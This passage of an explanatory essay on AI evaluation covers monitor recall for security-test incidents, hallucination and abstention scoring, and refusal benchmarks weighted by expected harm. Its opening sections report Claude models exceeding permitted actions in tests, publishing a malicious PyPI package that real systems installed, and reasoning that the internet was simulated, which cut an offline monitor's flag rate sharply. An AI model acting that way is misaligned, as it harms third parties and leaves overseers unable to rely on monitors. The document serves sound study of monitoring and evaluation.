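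The result also depends on how severe an incident had to be for Anthropic to count it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal real-world impact. They are consistent with the September result, but they show that it did not cover everything Claude had done wrong.

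### Replaying the incidents through other monitors

Known incidents can also test monitors that were not running at the time. Anthropic replayed the first three through several of them, with these results:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop users from misusing Claude | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier, which blocks risky actions by coding agents | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
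| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% during the attack | flagged, but only because the model noted the harm |

The cyber classifiers have the best record, flagging three out of three transcripts, but they are the least useful for finding incidents like these. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. They would presumably flag most legitimate exercises too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. Their perfect recall shows very little without a false positive rate on ordinary security exercises.

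The offline monitor's failure is more informative. This monitor is part of the monitoring that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes, and it also has two stages. A Claude model reads the transcript, then a filter screens what the model flags. In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, their results and the user's messages, without the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

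Flagging 1% of a long run's actions is no use if harmless runs get about as many flags. The offline monitor caught two of three incidents, so the 95% interval for its catch rate is 9% to 99%. It would probably have missed one of those two, the internal model's attack, if that model had not noticed and described the harm it had caused.

Outside review hasn't yet filled this gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using only the Risk Report itself, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not independently measure a monitor's recall. By 9 September, Anthropic and METR had signed a separate agreement to investigate the incidents. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, which would make such a measurement possible.

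### Three ways to look for misses

The most direct check is to insert transcripts of known break-ins before the first stage, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many come out at the end. If 59 varied cases go in and all come out, the lower bound on recall is 95%. Inserting them only before the second stage would not measure how many break-ins the first stage rejects.

Anthropic already has transcripts it could plant to test the search. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 123 of 150 runs (82%). But these 123 runs resemble each other, and in all of them the model treated either the systems or the people it met as fake. They would help show whether the search misses incidents when the model's reasoning is persuasive, but would be less useful for testing whether it catches a model that has identified its target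 as real. A planted set should include both kinds of case, as well as attacks that leave no public address in the transcript. It would still be limited to kinds of incident that somebody has thought of.

Testers can also review a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage rejected, but this works even less well for incidents this rare than for abuse images. If the first stage rejected ten incidents among about 472 million transcripts, a tester who checked 10,000 at random would have a 0.02% chance of finding one.

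The first stage looks for signs of internet access, which is more common than incidents, so the same sample is far more useful for measuring how often it misses that access. If 5 of the 10,000 rejected transcripts in the sample had internet access, about 236,000 of all the rejected ones probably would, with a wide 95% interval of about 77,000 to 550,000. If a million of the escalated transcripts really had internet access, the first stage's recall for it would be about 81%. Its recall for incidents could differ, but a first stage that often misses internet access will probably miss some break-ins too.

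A third check compares independent searches, using the overlap method described for image classifiers. The wide search and the earlier ones found the same four incidents, so the method estimates that none remain. But the searches were far from independent, because the later one looked for features of the incidents that the earlier ones had found. Network logs would be a better comparison because they record connections regardless of what the model wrote about them. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed both logs and transcripts more thoroughly.

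Breast-screening programmes have another way to count misses, because overlooked cancers often cause symptoms before the next appointment. The equivalent for Anthropic's search would be a complaint from an organization that Claude had broken into. Waiting for complaints seems an unreliable way to find misses, because neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in.

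### When one classifier grades another

Misuse by customers is common enough for Anthropic to publish a recall figure for its self-assessment monitor, which is 78% at a 1% false positive rate. But recall was measured against the judgements of a stronger classifier, so the figure leaves out any harmful conversations that both the monitor and that classifier missed.

Suppose the stronger classifier finds a share s of all harmful conversations, and all its flags are correct. Write u for the monitor's recall on the harmful conversations that the classifier misses. Then

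true recall = s × 78% + (1 − s) × u

If the monitor does just as well on the conversations the classifier misses, u is 78% and so is true recall. If the two share blind spots, u is lower and the published figure is too high:

| Share the stronger classifier finds (s) | u = 78% | u = 40% | u = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 78% | 59% | 44% |

The monitor and the reference classifier are likely to share blind spots if the monitor learned from a similar model. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. A monitor trained this way can learn its teacher's mistakes. If the reference classifier makes the same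 mistakes, the test can't detect them, and imitating the teacher more closely will look like better recall.

There is some evidence that self-assessment does more than imitate. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, recall in those categories hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. The monitor can therefore recognize kinds of harm it was not trained on, but this doesn't show that it can recognize harm its reference misses. Better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. So u is above zero, but a list of successes can't show by how much.

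Mistakes by the reference classifier can also make recall look too low, as wrong labels did for HaloGuard. Human reviewers can check for this by reading a sample of the conversations on which the reference classifier and the system being tested disagree. Conversations that neither flags are much harder to check. The planted cases help here too, because the testers already know the right answer.

### Recall by severity

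Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations. This figure is more useful than the overall 78%, which by itself would be consistent with very different monitors. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 50 of them high-priority:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority conversations found, of 50 | 47 (94%) | 15 (30%) |
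| Others found, of 950 | 733 (77%) | 765 (81%) |
| All found, of 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |

A and B both have an overall recall of 78%, but A misses 3 of the most serious conversations and B misses 35. Overall recall can even rise while protection gets worse, if a new version finds more of the many minor violations but fewer of the rare serious ones. A report should therefore give recall and the number of cases at each severity level. With only 50 high-priority conversations, the 95% confidence interval around a recall of 94% would run from about 83% to 99%.

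The split is reliable only if the severity ratings are accurate. If the stronger classifier also decides which conversations are high-priority, the 94% leaves out any serious conversations it underrated. The Mythos 5 incident illustrates the risk, since a classifier that labels an attack as simulated may give it a low priority or not flag it at all. Human ratings, or ratings based on the damage that followed, would avoid some of this circularity.

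A miss also matters less when the misuse is repeated. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups each day's flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. The monitor flagged one customer for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. If it had caught only 1% as many, it would still have raised about 1,000 flags, enough to identify the account. Three of the four break-ins during security tests each happened in a single run, so a search that missed that run's transcript would have missed the break-in.

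## Honesty tests: how "I don't know" changes the score

A monitor has to flag a case or leave it alone, but a model asked a factual question can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Abstaining avoids a false answer but may keep the user from getting a true one. The designer of an honesty test has to decide how many points an abstention earns, and that decision can change which of two models looks more honest.

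### Similar accuracy, nearly three times the false answers

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies a research paper of the same name, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results were:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
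| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy. But it attempted 51 more questions in every hundred, and got two more right and 49 more wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, and accuracy measures only the correct answers.

### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible. In the paper behind the post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model doesn't know somebody's birthday. It has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know.

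In general, a guess with probability c of being right scores c points on average, and an abstention scores zero. At least one possible answer has c above zero, so abstaining is never the best strategy under this scoring, however unsure the model is. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models also grade some of the other nine, and they occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct, which slightly increases the advantage of guessing.

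The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how strongly scoreboards influence what developers train their models to do. Some models have become much less prone to guess even though most tests still reward guessing.

### The confidence-target rule

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have subtracted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in AI tests, with the penalty set to match a stated confidence level.

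Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A model with probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c)k

points if it answers. This is above zero when c/(1 − c) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only when c exceeds some target t, the tester sets k = t/(1 − t). The table shows what an answer is then worth to a model that is 80% sure:

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
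|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

The choice of t can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 70 / 20 / 10 | 50 / 5 / 45 |
| Score with no penalty | 70 | 50 |
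| Score at t = 0.5 | 50 | 45 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 10 | 35 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −110 | 5 |

A gives 20 more right answers than B and 15 more wrong ones, so the two tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 20/15, or 1.33, which corresponds to a target of 57%. The SimpleQA models tie at a penalty of 2/49, which corresponds to a target of about 4%. gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twenty-fourth as much harm as a right answer does good.

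This comparison is a little unfair to A, because the instructions didn't state the penalty. Suppose A was about 95% confident in half of its 90 answers and got 43 of those 45 right, but was only 60% confident in the rest and got 27 right. If the instructions had stated a target of 0.75, A could have given only the first 45 answers and scored 43 − 6 = 37, just ahead of B. With a target of 0.9, those answers would have scored 25. B might have improved too, but A's score collapsed at strict targets because it answered without being given the penalty.

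Kalai and colleagues want each question to include a confidence target, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". They want these targets added to the tests that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if hundreds of better-known tests still reward guesses.

### One name, three hallucination rates

Even without a penalty, the same three counts can produce very different headlines. Write R, W and A for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On the SimpleQA results:

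| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | R / (R + W + A) | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | R / (R + W) | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | W / (R + W + A) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | W / (R + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | W / (W + A) | 33% | 99% |
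| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 100(R − W) / (R + W + A) | −4 | −51 |

Any of the three middle measures could reasonably be called the "hallucination rate", so gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate is 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the measure. OpenAI's post uses wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, uses wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, which gives 33%, and groups partial answers with abstentions.

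The hallucination rate is easily confused with the share of all answers that are wrong. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes Artificial Analysis's rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model therefore got 54% of the questions right and 88% of the remaining 46% wrong, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives 13 or 14 points, which matches the model's published net score of 13.

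A model can look good on some of these measures by answering few questions or none. A model that answers a single easy question correctly and declines the rest has 100% accuracy on attempted questions. One that declines everything has a hallucination rate of zero under Artificial Analysis's definition.

Under that definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, so its rate is 10/40, or 25%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, so its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

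### The Omniscience Index in late 2026

Artificial Analysis's own honesty test is AA-Omniscience. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. This is the confidence-target rule at t = 0.5, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

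When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 36 models. Similarly, a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have beaten Sergeant Finley on accuracy.

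Scores have risen a lot since then. As of about early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The October revision removed questions that models had largely mastered, and scores on it were about two points lower on average, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

The published figures are enough to work out the rest for two of these models:

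| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | about 5 | about 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37 | about 10 |
| Hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it | 11% | about 69% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (the Omniscience Index) | 54 | 46 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | about 45 | about 2 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | about 17 | about −130 |

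The scores come from unrounded figures. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the list, but it gave almost five times as many false answers as Carbon. The two would tie at a target of about 35%, so Carbon is the better choice for most uses where a false answer does real harm.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon was not among the top three on the index, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It must have declined, or only partly answered, roughly half of them, which the 4% rate does not show.

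Changes between versions of a model need the same care. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The nine-point rise in hallucination rate amounts to only 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, and the model also gave 1.8 more right ones, so the index score stayed level. At a target of 0.75, Fable 5.1 would have scored between three and four points lower than Fable 5.

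OpenAI's models changed more. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy rose by four points. Since the share of questions not answered correctly also shrank, wrong answers must have fallen by at least 45%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The questions had changed in between, so it is unclear whether Astra's higher rate is a step back. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

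A model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a rate of 59% answers about 24% of all questions wrongly, and about 28% of its attempts are wrong. So Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false.

### How a composite score can punish knowledge

Most people never see these separate figures, because Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into one Intelligence Index. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and "non-hallucination" for 5%. Counting false answers in a main scoreboard is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

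The composite score could fall even when a model answers more questions correctly. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable 5.1's results contribute 0.10 × 68 + 0.05 × 31, or about 8.4 points. Suppose the model learned the answers to the ten questions in each hundred that it had declined or partly answered. Accuracy would rise to 78% and the number of false answers would stay at 22. But every question it didn't get right would now be a false answer, so its hallucination rate would be 100% and the contribution would fall to 7.8 points. The Omniscience Index would rise from 46 to 56. Using right minus wrong in the composite would remove the problem.

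### When the information is missing

Every question on SimpleQA and Omniscience has an answer, so abstaining indicates a gap in the model's knowledge. Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. For those, "There isn't enough information" is the correct answer and should earn full marks.

*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested this with development boards, the small circuit boards that engineers and hobbyists use to build electronics. Each of its 298 scenarios describes something a person plans to do with a particular board, and the model has to reply "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient-info". For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts on the relevant pin, but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. Each correct label comes from comparing the planned setup with the manufacturer's documented limits. In 41 scenarios,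 the description omits the quantity needed to judge whether the plan is safe.

They tested six small open models. With the board's rules in the prompt and instructions to reason in four steps, the results were:

| Model | All scenarios | Clear violations | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.1% | 77.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 66.4% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 71.7% | 4.9% |
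| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.7% | 70.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.3% | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 46.3% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| Always answering "unsafe" | 48.3% | 100% | 0.0% |

All six models caught most violations but almost never flagged missing information. No model used the "insufficient-info" verdict more than about 12 times in 298 scenarios. Of the 27 scenarios that every model got wrong, 26 had missing information.

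Overall accuracy can't show whether a model says "I don't know" when it should, because only 14% of the scenarios lack information. A model that never gave that verdict could still score 86%. Accuracy on violations isn't a much better guide to safety, because a model that says "unsafe" most of the time will catch most of them. Llama-3.2-3B did best on violations but got only 26% of the ordinary, within-limits operations right.

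Yang and colleagues also report "dangerous acceptance", the share of unsafe operations that a model calls safe. It averaged 66.3% with prompts that had neither the rules nor the four steps, and 24.7% with the fuller prompt. But the share of safe operations that models called unsafe rose from 35.4% to 48.2%, so part of the improvement probably came from models saying "unsafe" more often overall. Dangerous acceptance also leaves out the 41 scenarios with missing information, where a confident "safe" could also burn out a board.

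Some of the correct verdicts look like lucky guesses. A language model judged 216 of the explanations, and 62.8% of those that came with a correct verdict used the wrong rule or contained some other mistake. The tested models have at most 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, so these results are weak evidence of how often the best current models overlook missing information. Measuring that would require testing those models and reporting the 41 scenarios separately.

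### Error rate against share answered

A model that abstains often is hard to compare with one that rarely does, because each has in effect picked its own confidence threshold for answering. Testers can compare them using a risk–coverage curve, which resembles an ROC curve. They obtain a confidence score for every answer, sort the answers from most to least confident, and calculate the error rate if the model answered only the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. The curve plots the share of questions answered on the horizontal axis and the share of those answers that are wrong on the vertical axis.

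At the right-hand end of the curve, the model answers every question, so its error rate is 1 minus its accuracy. As the curve moves left, the model drops its least confident answers, and the error rate falls if confidence predicts correctness. If it doesn't, the curve is flat, and abstaining reduces the number of errors only by reducing the number of answers.

The SimpleQA results provide one point on each model's curve. o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 76% of those wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% and got 54% of those wrong. If o4-mini had also answered only 48% and had known exactly which of its answers were right, it would have kept all 24 correct answers per hundred questions, for an error rate of 50%. If it had no idea which were right, its error rate would have stayed at 76%. gpt-5-thinking-mini behaved better on this test, but we can't tell from the published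 numbers whether it is better at telling what it knows or just more cautious.

The curve can hide dangerous cases in the same way as any other average. Imagine a health chatbot that faces 1,000 questions, of which 100 are high-stakes ones about drug doses and interactions:

| Confidence threshold | Share answered | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
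| Strict | 55% | 20/550 = 3.6% | 10/500 = 2.0% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Medium | 83% | 55/830 = 6.6% | 35/750 = 4.7% | 20/80 = 25% |
| None | 100% | 130/1,000 = 13% | 100/900 = 11% | 30/100 = 30% |

An operator who wants an error rate below 5% would choose the strict threshold, and one in five answers about drugs would still be wrong. Tightening the threshold cuts the error rate by more than four fifths on ordinary questions but by only a third on high-stakes ones, because the chatbot is nearly as confident when it is wrong about drugs as when it is right. A stricter threshold won't fix that, but the operator could send every drug question to a pharmacist instead.

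Kalai and colleagues suggest a version that needs no confidence scores. The tester repeats the questions with different confidence targets in the instructions and checks how accuracy and errors change. At t = 0.9, a model that follows the instructions should be wrong on no more than 10% of the questions it answers. The chatbot above, at its strict threshold, would pass this check on all questions together but fail it on the high-stakes ones.

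Scores broken down by subject only partly show how models do on dangerous questions. Artificial Analysis publishes Omniscience scores for health and law, but colours them relative to other models' scores, so a model can get a green cell in a subject where it still makes many errors. Subject is also a poor guide to stakes, since a question about the history of a hospital and one about a child's dose of paracetamol both count as health. Yang and colleagues cite NOHARM, a medical benchmark from 2025, as evidence that even models with strong scores on knowledge tests can make potentially harmful recommendations.

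A separate curve needs plenty of high-stakes questions. In the example, 10 wrong answers out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 11% to 33% for the error rate, and a model that declines many of the questions leaves fewer answers to count.

### Who should set the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done by a wrong answer, which depends on the question, the use and the user. A wrong guess does almost no harm in a pub quiz. For a drug dose, somebody might want 99% confidence, which means a penalty of 99 for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about five answers in a hundred wrong, so its score would then be near −390. The researchers argue that stating the target makes grading fair even if the target is arbitrary or random, because every model is told the rules.

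That is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which model to buy. The developer could help by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and letting buyers apply their own penalty. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the rule also penalizes all wrong answers to a question equally, so an answer giving a dose 5% too high loses as many points as one giving a dose ten times too high.

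Another worry is that a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less well afterwards. Asking a model to state its confidence may not help, since stated confidence worked poorly for the safety filters in the Apple study. The confidence-target rule only requires the model to answer or abstain, but that choice still depends on some internal estimate. A bad estimate does at least show up in the score. At t = 0.9, a model that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time loses an average of two points per answer, while ordinary accuracy scoring would give it 0.7.

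The objection that seems hardest to dismiss is that abstaining isn't free. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and gets "I don't know" from a model that could have answered correctly, may take them anyway. Refusals of harmless requests have the same kind of cost. The rule can include it. If an abstention costs d points, answering is better whenever

c > (k − d) / (1 + k)

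With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and none for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If each abstention loses 1 point, it should answer when it is more than 80% confident. Setting the abstention penalty d to zero is also a choice, and it favours cautious models.

How much an abstention hurts the user also depends on what the model offers instead of a verdict. In the BoardSafety scenarios with a missing voltage, a model that replies only "insufficient-info" leaves the user without a next step, while one that asks which power supply the user has can give a verdict one message later. A test that grades only the first reply gives both models the same score.

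## Refusal benchmarks and system cards: from pass rate to expected harm

A refusal benchmark sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and reports the share it refuses. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A refusal rate gives every request the same weight, but a model's expected harm also depends on how often people make each kind of request and how much damage an answer does.

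### What 210 benchmarks report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on the share of responses that pass or fail. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those (about 7% of all the benchmarks) justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use their developers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason. The paper describes these counts, which come from hand coding, as indicative.

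Nearly all the benchmarks (198) mention uncertainty, but most do so in a disclaimer and few include a confidence interval. About two thirds (143) test only single exchanges, although some harms develop over a long conversation.

The researchers also object to calling a failure rate a probability, and prefer a term such as "observed frequency". If a model answers 5 of 100 harmful test prompts, the chance that it will answer a user's next harmful request isn't necessarily 5%, because the tester chose the prompts and users will send different ones.

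### Weighting refusals by how often people ask

To get closer to real use, the researchers propose a simple conversion:

expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here is the share of all queries that fall into a given category of harm. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Karne used to set thresholds. The main example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models.

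The paper's main table contains a mistake. Its last two rows have the right prevalences, but the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content are in each other's places. The violence row therefore multiplies out to 0.0015, while the table prints 0.0115. The appendix pairs the figures correctly, and recalculating from it gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Expected answers per million queries |
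|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

Haiku's failure rate was about nine times as high on sexual content as on self-harm, but the expected number of requests it answers is about a thousand times as high. The four refusal rates average 89.6%, but weighting them by how often people make each kind of request lowers the average to 81.5%, because six in seven of these requests are for sexual content.

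The conversion preserves the ranking of models within a category but not for the total, though the researchers state the claim without that qualification. Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on average across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. Yet Opus is expected to give about 20,000 answers per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content.

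The conversion assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble those in WildChat. They may not, since benchmark prompts tend to be openly harmful, while many real messages with sexual content could be requests for ordinary adult fiction. The researchers acknowledge that WildChat's users aren't a random sample of chatbot users, and they present the estimates as a way to compare orders of magnitude.

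### Adding severity

Exposure treats all answers in all categories as equally bad. For Haiku, an answer about self-harm would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as one about sexual content for the two categories to contribute equal expected harm. Some people would accept that ratio and others wouldn't, but readers who see only the refusal rates have no reason to consider it.

The researchers worked through one example in money, using GPT-4 Turbo and copyright. They imagined a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries:

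| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million |
| Attempts to get round the model's safety training | 1% of queries | 36,500 |
| Successful attempts | 0.6%, from a benchmark | 219 |
| Lawsuits | 0.2% of infringements | 0.44 |
| Damages | $31,591 per award | about $14,000 |

They rounded each factor to a power or half power of ten and arrived at $10,000. They had no figure for how many of the attempts involve copyrighted material, so they counted all of them, which probably makes the estimate too high.

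The choice of award, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. The $31,591 is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical award, but an expected cost requires the mean. If awards followed a log-normal distribution with the reported spread, about 95% of them would fall between $345 and $2.9 million. The mean would be about 13 times the typical award, raising the expected cost to roughly $180,000 a year. The researchers deliberately chose typical severity to avoid a worst-case estimate, but when a few cases cause most of the harm, leaving them out makes the expected harm far too low.

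A second example uses newer models and estimates how often US teenagers get poor responses about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
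| Responses below "good" | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Estimated interactions per month | 46,200 | 2,300 |
| Potential-harm burden | 15,900 | 1,200 |
| Burden per interaction | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The burden is the number of interactions multiplied by the severity of the scenarios and by how far the responses fell short. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's total burden was about 14 times Sonnet's, entirely because ChatGPT has a larger audience. Sonnet's burden per interaction was higher. The total is more useful to a public health agency deciding where to act first, and the burden per interaction is more useful to a school choosing a chatbot. These figures are rough, because a language model graded the responses and matched an expert's rating exactly on only 77% of a sample of 30.

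### What zero failures proves

Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm request in AIR 2024, so the conversion gives it an expected exposure of zero. The self-harm refusal rates of all 20 models in the appendix are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the category had about 90 requests, too few to rule out rare failures.

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

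(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be lower than the bound. A model that passes 1,000 trials may have a failure rate of zero, but the test cannot distinguish it from a model with a rate of one in a thousand, which would have a 37% chance of passing every trial. At a failure rate of 3.3%, Sonnet would answer about 16 of the 500 self-harm requests in every million queries. That is more than the 11 estimated for Haiku, which failed on about two of the 90 test requests, so the test is too small to show which model is safer on self-harm.

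When a model has no failures on a test, splitting the results by severity raises the upper bound on the failure rate for each group. If the model refuses all 1,000 requests, the upper bound for the whole test is 0.3%. If 50 of those requests are severe, the upper bound for severe requests is 5.8%.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who sends 100 requests ten times each gets 1,000 responses, but if the model always treats a given request the same way, the test contains only 100 separate trials and the bound is 3%. And the requests must be similar to those the model will receive. Finding no failures on direct questions does not bound the failure rate for requests disguised as fiction.

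### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who can't run three million trials can learn more from each request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close a model came to failing on requests it answered safely.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test samples one answer per query, so it will almost always record a pass whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

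The forecast looks at how the worst elicitation probability grows as the number of queries grows. Here is an invented example based on a test of 1,000 queries:

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

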